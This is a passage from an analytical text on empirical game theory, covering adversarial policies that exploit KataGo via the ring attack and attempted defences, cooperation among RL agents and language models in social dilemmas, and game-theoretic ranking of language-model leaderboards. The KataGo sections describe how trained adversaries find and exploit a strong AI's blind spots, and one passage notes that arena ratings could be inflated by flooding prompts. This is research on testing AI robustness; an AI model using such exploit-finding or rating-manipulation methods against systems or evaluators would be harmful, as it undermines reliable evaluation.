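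In the same way, one round of policy-space response oracles can test any payoff table. The researcher trains a new agent against the table's equilibrium mixture, then measures its payoff against that mixture in fresh games. Apart from sampling error, a positive payoff proves that the mixture was not an equilibrium of the underlying game. Failure to find one is much weaker evidence that it was, because a different learner or more training might succeed. For example, after Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against early passing, testing it against only the first adversary would have suggested that the program was safe.

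You also can't tell from a positive payoff why the new agent wins. An ordinary Go program could beat KataGo if it trained for longer or searched more deeply. Wang and colleagues therefore kept track of the computation they used and checked whether weaker players could beat the adversary. It lost to amateurs, which indicates that it was exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go overall.

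The same test applies to the enlarged table. Its equilibrium mixes KataGo, the professional and the adversary about equally, and one promising reply is a professional who has learned the ring attack. Suppose this player can recognise the opponent from its opening moves, beats KataGo as often as the team's expert beat the program on the server (93%), always beats the adversary, and wins half its games against the other professional. It then averages about 0.31 against the mixture. With this fifth row added, KataGo has no weight in any equilibrium. Its weight has fallen from 1 to about a third and then to zero, although its results against the original two humans have not changed.

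### Attempts to make Go programs robust

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against an updated network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the updated network at 4,096 visits. However, it became weaker against the old network, where its win rate fell from 97% to 56%.

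Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new opponents against each defended program:

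| Defended program | New opponent | Program's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
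| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment also produced an empirical game, in which successive adversaries played successive versions of KataGo. When it used at least a moderate amount of search, each version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The last version therefore looks secure against the adversaries from the first eight rounds, but the separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games against it after less than 5% as much training. As in the AlphaStar league, the order in the table reflects which agents trained against which.

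The defences did make attacks harder to train. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolate that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days, compared with about 1,200 for a similar rate against the original. Estimating the training needed is more informative than comparing win rates alone, because a lower win rate might mean that a program is less exploitable or only that its attackers stopped training too soon.

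For the same reason, tests against a fixed adversary are weak evidence that a defence works. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional layers with transformer layers and substantially reduces the original adversary's success rate, which was about 70% without the change. But adding positions to KataGo's training had reduced that adversary's success rate to zero in games with search, and retraining the adversary restored many of its wins.

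The weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many possible variations to cover with examples. KataGo has since gained transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that provides Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play. Stronger play isn't evidence of robustness, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness.

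Ke Jie, a top player who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a weak player, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The article gives no game records, so it is weak evidence about current versions.

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest training with a population of opponents instead of self-play alone. A population gives a program more varied opponents, but it may still lack one that can beat it. In the fighting game mentioned earlier, even the league's highest-rated agent usually lost to a newly trained opponent.

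### Do cycles fade near the top of skill?

Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the spinning-top hypothesis, under which cycles should be rare among very strong players. If "very strong" means the strongest programs people have built, KataGo is a clear counterexample. It was the best publicly available Go program, and it belongs to a cycle with a professional and a beginner-level opponent.

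The hypothesis, however, is about how many cycles the underlying game contains at each level of skill. In Go, that game includes perfect play, which can't be part of a cycle. KataGo's losses prove that it doesn't play perfectly, but one cycle doesn't show how common cycles are at its level or how quickly they become rarer above it.

The result fits Czarnecki and colleagues' warning about training against too small a population. Here the population was KataGo alone, and training produced an adversary that amateurs can beat. An adversary that also had to beat professionals would have had to learn to play Go well.

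Their suggestion that agents that search ahead can rely on simple training, such as self-play, is harder to defend, because KataGo used both search and self-play and a large gap remained. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that KataGo is still well below the narrow part of the top, but then the hypothesis gives little reason for confidence in any existing Go program.

The cycle also shows how much a measure of skill can depend on the population. In the four-player table, Nash clustering puts KataGo, the professional and the adversary in the first cluster and the amateur in the second, so the adversary ranks above the amateur even though the amateur beats it 90% of the time.

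Exploitability is a severe measure of how far KataGo is from optimal play, because a game of Go ends in a win or a loss. A program that played perfectly except for one mistake would have almost the maximum exploitability if an opponent could steer every game to that mistake. Most of KataGo's moves could therefore be good despite the bound of 0.473. The more telling evidence of weakness is that a beginner-level opponent can bring about the mistake so reliably, and that KataGo often still makes it after an enormous amount of search.

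Handicap games show the difference between ordinary strength and worst-case strength. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. In the deciding game, Shin avoided complicated fights and protected a lead in territory. The expert on Wang's team gave a KataGo-based program from 2022 a nine-stone head start and still won using the ring attack.

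## Foraging agents and language models in social dilemmas: games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game such as Go, a payoff table only has to record who wins. When two boats fish the same waters, both can do well or both can do badly. Game theorists call such games general-sum, and their payoff tables need a separate number for each player in every cell. Ranking agents by who beats whom can be misleading in these games, because an agent may outscore every opponent it meets and still earn less than two agents that help each other.

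### What makes a table a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each player has a reason not to. When two players in equal positions can each cooperate or defect, four payoffs describe the game:

- R: what each player gets if both cooperate
- P: what each gets if both defect
- T: what a defector gets from a cooperating partner
- S: what a cooperator gets from a defecting partner

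Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. The condition 2R > T + S means that players can't do as well by taking turns to exploit each other. The last two inequalities are the reasons to defect. If T > R, a player may defect out of greed, and if P > S, out of fear that the partner will defect. The paper gives these payoffs for three classic dilemmas:

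| | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a small payoff table, a player cooperates by picking a row. Leibo and colleagues wanted to study cooperation that takes many steps and has to be learned, so they trained agents in two grid worlds.

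In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, which grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Hits earn no points, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a single prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are within that radius.

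Each player was a small DQN that treated the other player as part of the environment. After 40 million steps, Gathering players fired more often when apples were scarce or hits removed a player for longer. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the capture radius was wider.

Leibo and colleagues then built payoff tables. For Gathering, they took their cooperators from settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from settings with scarce apples and long removals. They repeatedly drew a cooperator and a defector for each player position, ran each of the four pairings for an episode of 1,000 steps, and averaged the results until the four payoffs settled. They did this for each combination of scarcity and removal time.

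Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed is present because removing a rival frees up apples. Fear is present because two defectors take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a cooperator facing a defector gets none. Wolfpack produced all three classic dilemmas, depending on the settings. Both games also produced some payoff tables that weren't dilemmas.

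For games with more than two players, *SocialJax* (2025) replaces the four payoffs of the two-player game with two curves, one for the average payoff of cooperators and one for that of defectors, both plotted against the number of other players who cooperate.

### What the two labels leave out

In Gathering, the analyst has to decide which policies count as cooperative. The paper's formal definition uses a measure the analyst chooses, such as how often a player fires, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold are cooperative, those above the upper one are defecting, and those in between are neither. In the experiments, policies were instead labeled by the setting in which they had trained. A payoff table for scarce apples therefore includes "cooperators" that learned when apples were plentiful, and agents trained under scarcity might never develop such a policy.

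*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) constructs policies with many degrees of cooperation and plays them against each other in a game called Apple-Pear. At any fixed level of cooperation by the partner, an agent earned more by cooperating less, but both earned less when both cooperated less. In this game, a payoff table of only the most and least cooperative policies would fairly represent the policies between them.

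Policies that respond to their partner are harder to place on such a scale. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. A copier cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. Two copiers earn 30 each, as do two players who always cooperate. Two players who always defect earn 10 each. The choice of cooperator then determines the type of game:

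| Cooperator in the table | R | S | T | P | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Copier | 30 | 9 | 13 | 10 | Stag Hunt |

Both kinds of cooperator would pass a test that measures how often they defect when paired with their own kind. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when the table includes copiers, but not in the underlying game, because a player who copies for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 31 against a copier.

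Averaging over many policies can also hide incentives. If half the sampled policies produced the Stag Hunt payoffs above and half the Chicken payoffs, the averages would be R = T = 3.5 and S = P = 0.5. The averaged table has neither greed nor fear, so it isn't a dilemma, even though both original games are.

The strongest evidence that these payoff tables are incomplete is that larger networks made Gathering players more aggressive but made wolves more cooperative, even though both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff table records what finished policies earn, not how hard they are to learn. This matters if such models are to help people understand and control systems like traffic and the economy, as Leibo, Lanctot and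 colleagues (2017) hope in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. An intervention that looks right based on the table could fail because one of the behaviours is too hard to learn.

### Several equilibria and no rule for choosing

When a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all give the same payoffs, and a player can safely use the mixture from one while the opponent uses the mixture from another. Neither is guaranteed in general-sum games. In the Stag Hunt, if one player follows the cooperative equilibrium and the other follows the defecting one, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3, so the cooperator would have done better by defecting. In Chicken, each player prefers the equilibrium in which it alone defects, but if both defect, both get 0, the worst payoff in the table.

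Chicken and the Stag Hunt each have a mixed equilibrium too. With the payoffs above, players in both games cooperate half the time and earn 2 on average at this equilibrium. The two equilibria differ in stability under replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more become more common. In Chicken, the rarer strategy earns more, so a population that drifts away from an even split returns to it. In the Stag Hunt, the more common strategy earns more, so a population with 51% cooperators moves towards full cooperation and one with 49% moves towards full defection. The even split is therefore a plausible forecast for Chicken, but a population playing the Stag Hunt is unlikely to stay there.

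To predict which equilibrium of a Stag Hunt will occur, an analyst needs information that isn't in the payoff table, such as how the players started or whether they can make agreements.

### Choosing a language model as a strategy

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, study games in which each player picks a language model to act for it. The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every combination of models played each game three times, with instructions to maximise their own points. The four main games were:

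- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1.
- **Traveller's Dilemma.** Each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. If not, both start from the lower number, and the player who named it gains 2 while the other loses 2.
- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to contribute a point to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
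- **Trust game.** One player decides how much to invest with another, who at the same time decides whether to share the returns.

In all four games, purely self-interested reasoning leads to defection. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, which lowered its score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when both defect.

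Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways meant to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates. The first column of results gives every model an equal share of the population, and the second shows the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics:

| Mechanism | Change to the game | Equal shares | After replicator dynamics |
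|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see recent moves | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, simple | Partners change, but players see a partner's recent games | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, detailed | Players also see the records of a partner's past partners | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator choose for them, by a plan announced in advance | 0.695 | 1.000 |
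| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The two reputation rows have no second result because partners changed every round, so the games didn't yield a payoff for each combination of models. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the plans and voted on them. Tewolde warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a different procedure could change the order of the mechanisms.

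The paper proves that repetition, detailed reputation, mediation and contracts can each support cooperation as an equilibrium. For repetition and detailed reputation, the proof assumes that future rounds are likely enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theorem doesn't predict the high scores in the last column. Those scores also depend on the six models and their equal starting shares. A seventh model trained to exploit the others could lead the population to a different outcome.

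The models also played a Stag Hunt in which mutual cooperation yields 5. Without any mechanism, they averaged 3.67, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to reach the better equilibrium. Replicator dynamics raised the average to 5.00. With equal starting shares, this population began on the side of the tipping point that leads to mutual cooperation.

Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination, and Tewolde and colleagues rely on averages over many combinations. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, plus or minus 0.62. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran every pairing of ten smaller models 300 times in five one-round games. The share of differences between models that they could detect did not level off until about 150 runs.

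### When an equilibrium is a prediction

People choose which language models to use, so an equilibrium of the CoopEval table could in principle predict their choices. In most empirical games, nobody makes such a choice. No one selects Atari games to lower an agent's score, and a Go professional can't switch to being KataGo. An equilibrium mixture in those tables is a way of weighting results. The weights can help, for instance, to cancel the effect of duplicate agents, but they don't predict how often anyone will use each agent. Policy-space response oracles use the mixture differently, to draw opponents during training.

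An equilibrium predicts which agents people will choose only if they care about the payoffs in the table and can pick any of the listed agents. They must also have a way to learn which choices give higher payoffs, and if there are several equilibria, something must lead them to one rather than another. Replicator dynamics are one possible process, since Tewolde argues that users may copy or select agents that get higher payoffs.

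Mammadli and colleagues give reasons to doubt that users' real choices of model would closely follow a table of game payoffs. Larger models earned slightly more in their games (a correlation of 0.37 between size and payoff), but the correlation became −0.54 when the score gave equal weight to payoff and cost. The table therefore doesn't show the payoffs for users who care about price. Users also see only the results of the model they chose, and may not know which model the other side is using. The researchers tested several methods that learn from experience which model to use. The best of these, a simple method that used only past results, still did worse than the best single model.

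People won't necessarily all choose the model with the highest average payoff. In Mammadli's version of Chicken, that was the 3-billion-parameter Granite model, which never defected. The 8-billion-parameter version defected 96% of the time. If everyone used the smaller model, anyone who switched to the larger one would gain, because defecting is the best reply to an opponent that never defects.

A prediction also depends on whose interests the choice serves. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyse companies whose AI systems advise many clients, each company trying to maximise its clients' total payoff. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, R = −2, S = −5, T = 0 and P = −4. If clients choose for themselves, everyone defects and gets −4. Now suppose one company advises 90% of clients and another the remaining 10%, and that clients meet at random. In the only equilibrium,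 the large company tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect:

- The large company's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. If they defected, they would get −4.
- The small company's clients average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. If they cooperated, they would get −2.

The large company cooperates because its clients mostly meet one another. Both analyses use the same payoffs for the base game and differ only in who chooses.

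The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack learn by adjusting their networks a little at a time. They never choose between a trained cooperator and a trained defector, which are the rows of the payoff matrix. Training therefore won't necessarily produce defectors even if mutual defection is an equilibrium of that matrix, and the effect of network size shows that other factors also influence what the agents learn.

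### Cells filled by whatever happened

Researchers decided who would play whom in the CoopEval and Gathering tables, but in *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) built their tables from pairs of moves that arose during play. They simulated 300 phone calls, with language models playing both a scammer, who wants a victim's card details, and a baiter, who pretends to be a victim to waste the scammer's time. On each turn, the scammer chose one of ten moves, such as urgency or reassurance, and the baiter chose one of ten others, such as delay or counter-questioning. The entry for a pair of moves is the scammer's average score over all the turns in which that pair occurred, and the baiter's score is the same number with the sign reversed.

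Each row in this table is a single move rather than a complete strategy, and the score after a turn counts everything the scammer has obtained so far in the call. One term of the score is 1/(1 − F), where F is the fraction of the card details obtained, and the term is capped when the scammer has them all. It is 1 when the scammer has nothing and 5 when the scammer has four fifths, whatever the baiter does next. A move that baiters tend to make late in bad calls will therefore look bad even if it helps.

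Suppose, for example, that delaying always leaves the scammer with one point less than questioning does, but that baiters mostly delay late in a call:

| Baiter's move | Scammer's score early | Scammer's score late | Early and late turns observed | Observed average | Average with equal numbers of early and late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 | 4 | 10 and 90 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Questioning | 2 | 5 | 90 and 10 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

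Questioning has a better observed average than delay, although delay is better at both stages. More calls of the same kind would make the averages more precise but would not remove this bias. Assigning moves at random would remove it, because each move would then occur equally often in good and bad situations.

Observed data also leave some cells nearly empty. DeepSeek's baiter used counter-questioning in 70% of its turns, but tried to extract information from the scammer in only about 0.1%, or roughly four turns out of 4,200, and those four have to cover ten cells. With some models, some scammer moves never occurred, so the averaging formula gives no value for them.

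Basta and colleagues computed an equilibrium for each model's table and used it as a benchmark for good play. DeepSeek's equilibrium puts 72% on counter-questioning, close to the 70% the model used, which they take as a sign that it learned an effective strategy. But the benchmark and the behaviour it is used to evaluate come from the same calls. Under the equilibrium, the baiter also draws from the same mixture on every turn, however the call is going. They acknowledge that averaging over turns discards the order of events, and suggest a model that keeps it.

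The scoring also gives little weight to wasting time, which is the baiter's purpose. The scammer loses only 5 points if the conversation lasts the full 50 turns, but gains 100 for a complete set of card details, even fake ones. A baiter that does well in this table therefore isn't necessarily the one that wastes the most time.

The comparison between models also calls for caution, because the same model played both scammer and baiter in each call. Scammers won 41% of calls with DeepSeek, 49% with GPT-4 and 88% with Mixtral. Basta and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is the best baiter, but its result could come from a good baiter or a poor scammer. Pairing each model's baiter with each model's scammer would separate these explanations, and would take nine sets of calls instead of three.

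## Language-model leaderboards read as games

The best-known ranking of language models also comes from a table of pairwise results. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry method to turn the votes into a rating for each model. This method uses the same formula as Elo but fits all the results at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

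A model's rating averages over votes on different prompts, so it depends on which prompts users submit. Suppose voters prefer X to Y on 70% of coding prompts and 30% of writing prompts. If users submit equal numbers of each, the two models get the same rating. If 80% of the prompts are about coding, X wins 62% of the votes and leads by 85 points. If only 20% are about coding, X trails by 85 points.

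Game Arena is a Kaggle platform where language models play games against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined ten games into one Bradley–Terry rating. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3. Opus 5 was stronger at most of the board games, but Sol won their poker match 118–82 and did better at bargaining.

Over-represented prompts are a bigger problem for an arena than for a fixed set of games. Marris and colleagues point out that anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, so a model's supporters could raise its rating by submitting many similar prompts that it answers well. Even if no one cheats, the people who submit prompts may want different things than most users do.

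Developers who compete for a high rating could make the imbalance worse. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* simulates this with artificial models and prompts that each combine several skills. A new model joined only if it got the highest rating. With Elo ratings, successive models specialised in whichever skills the first prompts emphasised. Adding the prompts that best separated the average pair of models narrowed the range of skills further.

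### A game between prompts and models

The paper's remedy is to treat the evaluation as a game with three players. Two of them, the king and the rebel, each choose a model, and the third chooses a prompt:

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| King | How strongly a judge prefers the king's answer, from −1 to +1 |
| Rebel | The king's payoff with the sign reversed, or −1 if both chose the same model |
| Prompt player | The size of the king's payoff, ignoring its sign |

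The prompt player gains whenever either answer is clearly better than the other. The rebel's penalty discourages the king and the rebel from settling on the same model, which would make every comparison a tie and the choice of prompt irrelevant. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by switching from its equilibrium strategy to always using that model. At an exact equilibrium, no rating can be above zero.

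This game isn't zero-sum, and it has many equilibria. In 80 of them, each player sticks to a single choice. These 80 involve only five prompts, and on each prompt one model beats all the others outright. Gemini 1.5 Pro wins on two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two and Gemini 1.5 Flash on one. The leaderboard would therefore depend on which equilibrium the analyst used.

To choose one equilibrium, the method starts with players who pick almost at random, gradually makes them more responsive to payoffs, and follows their mixed strategies to a Nash equilibrium. The usual starting point gives every option equal weight, so a copied prompt would start with two shares instead of one. The paper replaces ordinary entropy with affinity entropy, which treats options with identical payoffs as one, so copies split a single share.

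The data covered 17 models and the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, which were selected to distinguish between strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than human voters, compared the answers of every pair of models to every prompt, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgments.

Before any copying, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar, with a few models differing by one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, the model fell far down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. The researchers also tried near-copies, whose payoffs differed by up to 0.01. The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies, but the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually as they added up to 1,000 of them.

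For copies of strategies other than prompts, the paper relies on its theory and on small games such as Chicken. In its version of Chicken, each driver loses 12 points in a crash, and each swerves with probability 11/12 at the mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium has the highest ordinary entropy of the game's three. If each driver gets a second, identical "go straight" option, the mixed equilibrium has the lowest entropy, so a maximum-entropy rule would switch to a different one, while the new method keeps it.

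The Arena-Hard experiment is better evidence about the method than about the models. The model that came first was also the judge, and the paper warns that a judge may favour its own answers. All 17 models are also several generations old. The method is still in use. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Game Arena* to rank models from 31,472 games of Werewolf, an eight-player game of deception, because the method separates a model's skill from the luck of which role it gets.

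### Deviation ratings step by step

Deviation ratings, the method of Marris and colleagues, use a broader concept called a coarse correlated equilibrium and don't require choosing among equilibria. In this concept, a referee draws choices for all the players together, from a distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by deciding, before the draw, to ignore it and always use one fixed option. Because the referee draws the choices together, a coding prompt can regularly be paired with a model that is good at coding.

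If σ(a) is the probability of the joint choice a, a player's gain from always using option x is

gain(x) = the sum of σ(a) × [ payoff from x when the others follow a − payoff from a ] over all a.

Suppose three models have these scores on two prompts:

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

As in the three-player Atari game, each model player receives its own model's score minus the other's, and the prompt player receives the size of the difference. If the referee always gave both model players the specialist for the prompt, they would each score 1, and switching to C would cost 0.4. But the answers would always tie, so the prompt player would get zero either way and its gain from a fixed prompt would be zero. The algorithm looks for a distribution under which every player would lose by ignoring the referee:

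1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain, over all players and options, as small as possible. Half the time, this one gives both model players the right specialist, as before. The other half, it sets C against the wrong specialist, either A on writing or B on coding, with the two model players equally likely to get C. A model player then scores 0.65 on average and would score 0.60 by always using C, so C's gain is −0.05. The gain for each prompt is also −0.05.
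2. Fix those three ratings at −0.05.
3. Among the distributions that produce these ratings, make the largest remaining gain as small as possible. A and B would each score 0.50, so both get −0.15.
4. Repeat until every option has a rating.

C therefore ranks first. Suppose the benchmark contains nine copies of the coding prompt and one writing prompt. A would lead on the plain averages, with 0.9 to C's 0.6 and B's 0.1, but the deviation ratings would stay the same. If C scored only 0.4 on both prompts, A and B would tie for first.

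The ratings are unique, even though several distributions may produce them. Marris and colleagues also prove that a model never gets a lower rating than one it matches or beats in every situation. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

They applied the method to 2024 results from LiveBench, which scores models on 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, each with a different strength. Claude did well at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the tie doesn't show which models lead today.

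### Cycles in human votes

Voters whose individual rankings are consistent can still produce a cycle as a group. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) illustrates this classic paradox with three labelers. If one voter ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Three equally common kinds of prompt could produce the same cycle.

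*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured the cyclic component in a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the squared size of the log-odds, weighted by the number of votes.

Some of the cyclic component in the real votes is noise. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings, with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic component of the simulated votes averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one set in 20. The real votes are therefore very unlikely to come from a single rating per model. Their cyclic component exceeded the simulated level by the most on coding prompts.

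The departure is small, though. After a correction for noise, using a single rating per model lost about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a vote between equal models. A cyclic component doesn't prove that any three models form a cycle. The votes also cover only 74 of the 496 possible pairs, and the platform chose those 74.

### When the judge is a model

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The judge can then be a source of cycles itself. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges on the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. For each of four trios of models, they counted how often the judge's preferences among the three answers were inconsistent:

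| Trio of models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly ahead, the others close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, the third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. Position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, caused much of the inconsistency. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where no verdict changed, so position bias wasn't the only cause.

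Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the improvement from changing the judge's prompt limited. Cycles may also arise because a model switches between several consistent sets of priorities, an explanation that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes for cycles in models' own choices.

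Averaging over all instructions removed most of this inconsistency. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, which form 1,140 trios, and found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences. But because of the size of the margins, AlpacaEval's rankings, which use win rates against one fixed opponent, still depended on the choice of opponent. When the researchers tried each of the 20 models as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

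Both judges are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The difference between the two suggests that stronger judges are more consistent. But GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when comparing models of similar quality, and those comparisons determine the order at the top of a leaderboard.

### Models playing one another

In a game such as chess, the rules determine the winner, so a voter's taste or a judge's bias can't create a cycle. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) ran three round-robin tournaments among language models in each of five board games and found cycles in the graphs of who beat whom. With so few meetings per pair, luck could produce many such cycles.

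Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues collected far more data. Their ten poker players played 20,000 hands in each of the 45 possible pairings. The researchers used every sequence of deals twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the role of luck. GPT-5.2 won most of its 100-hand matches against every opponent, so no cycle can include it.

There is probably a cycle lower down. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, but lost to the other seven models by wide margins. If either Gemini model beat any of those seven, then that Gemini model, the model it beat and GPT-5 mini form a cycle. It would be surprising if Gemini 3 Flash had beaten none of the seven, since it won chips overall.

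Here too, the cycles could depend on whether the payoff is chips or match wins. Grok 4 won the third-most chips but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, because it won a lot of chips in a few of them.

The differences between games were larger than any in a single poker table. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess, where each pair of models played 40 games, but lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 came first in poker and fourth in chess. These models were current in February 2026, and newer ones have overtaken them.

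The November 2026 results from Plomecka and colleagues cover 39 models and 147,015 games or matches. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. Each of the ten games has equal weight, so games with more matches don't count for more. At least four of the top five models stayed in the top five under each of six other ways of combining the games.

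This data set is large but poorly suited to finding cycles. To save money, a scheduler gives a pair fewer games once the fitted ratings make it seem certain which model is stronger. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while those at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. Because the fit assumes that strength is transitive, results against other opponents can make it seem certain that A beats B, and the scheduler then reduces the games that might show otherwise. Plomecka and colleagues list the assumption of a single transitive strength among their limitations, and also note that equal weights ignore any redundancy among the games.

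### Objections and replies

Models on an arena answer separately rather than playing each other, and "A beats B" means only that a voter preferred A's answer. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compared LMArena's text leaderboard of 11 November 2026 with the same models' strength in newly generated games. The agreement was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-6 Astra did better in the games than its arena rank suggested, and Claude Fable 5.1 did worse.

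Voters can also miss real differences in quality. Xing gives an example in which A is better than B and B is better than C, but voters notice the gap between B and C much more easily than the other two gaps. The Bradley–Terry fit can then rank B above A, the same error that Bertrand and colleagues describe for Elo.

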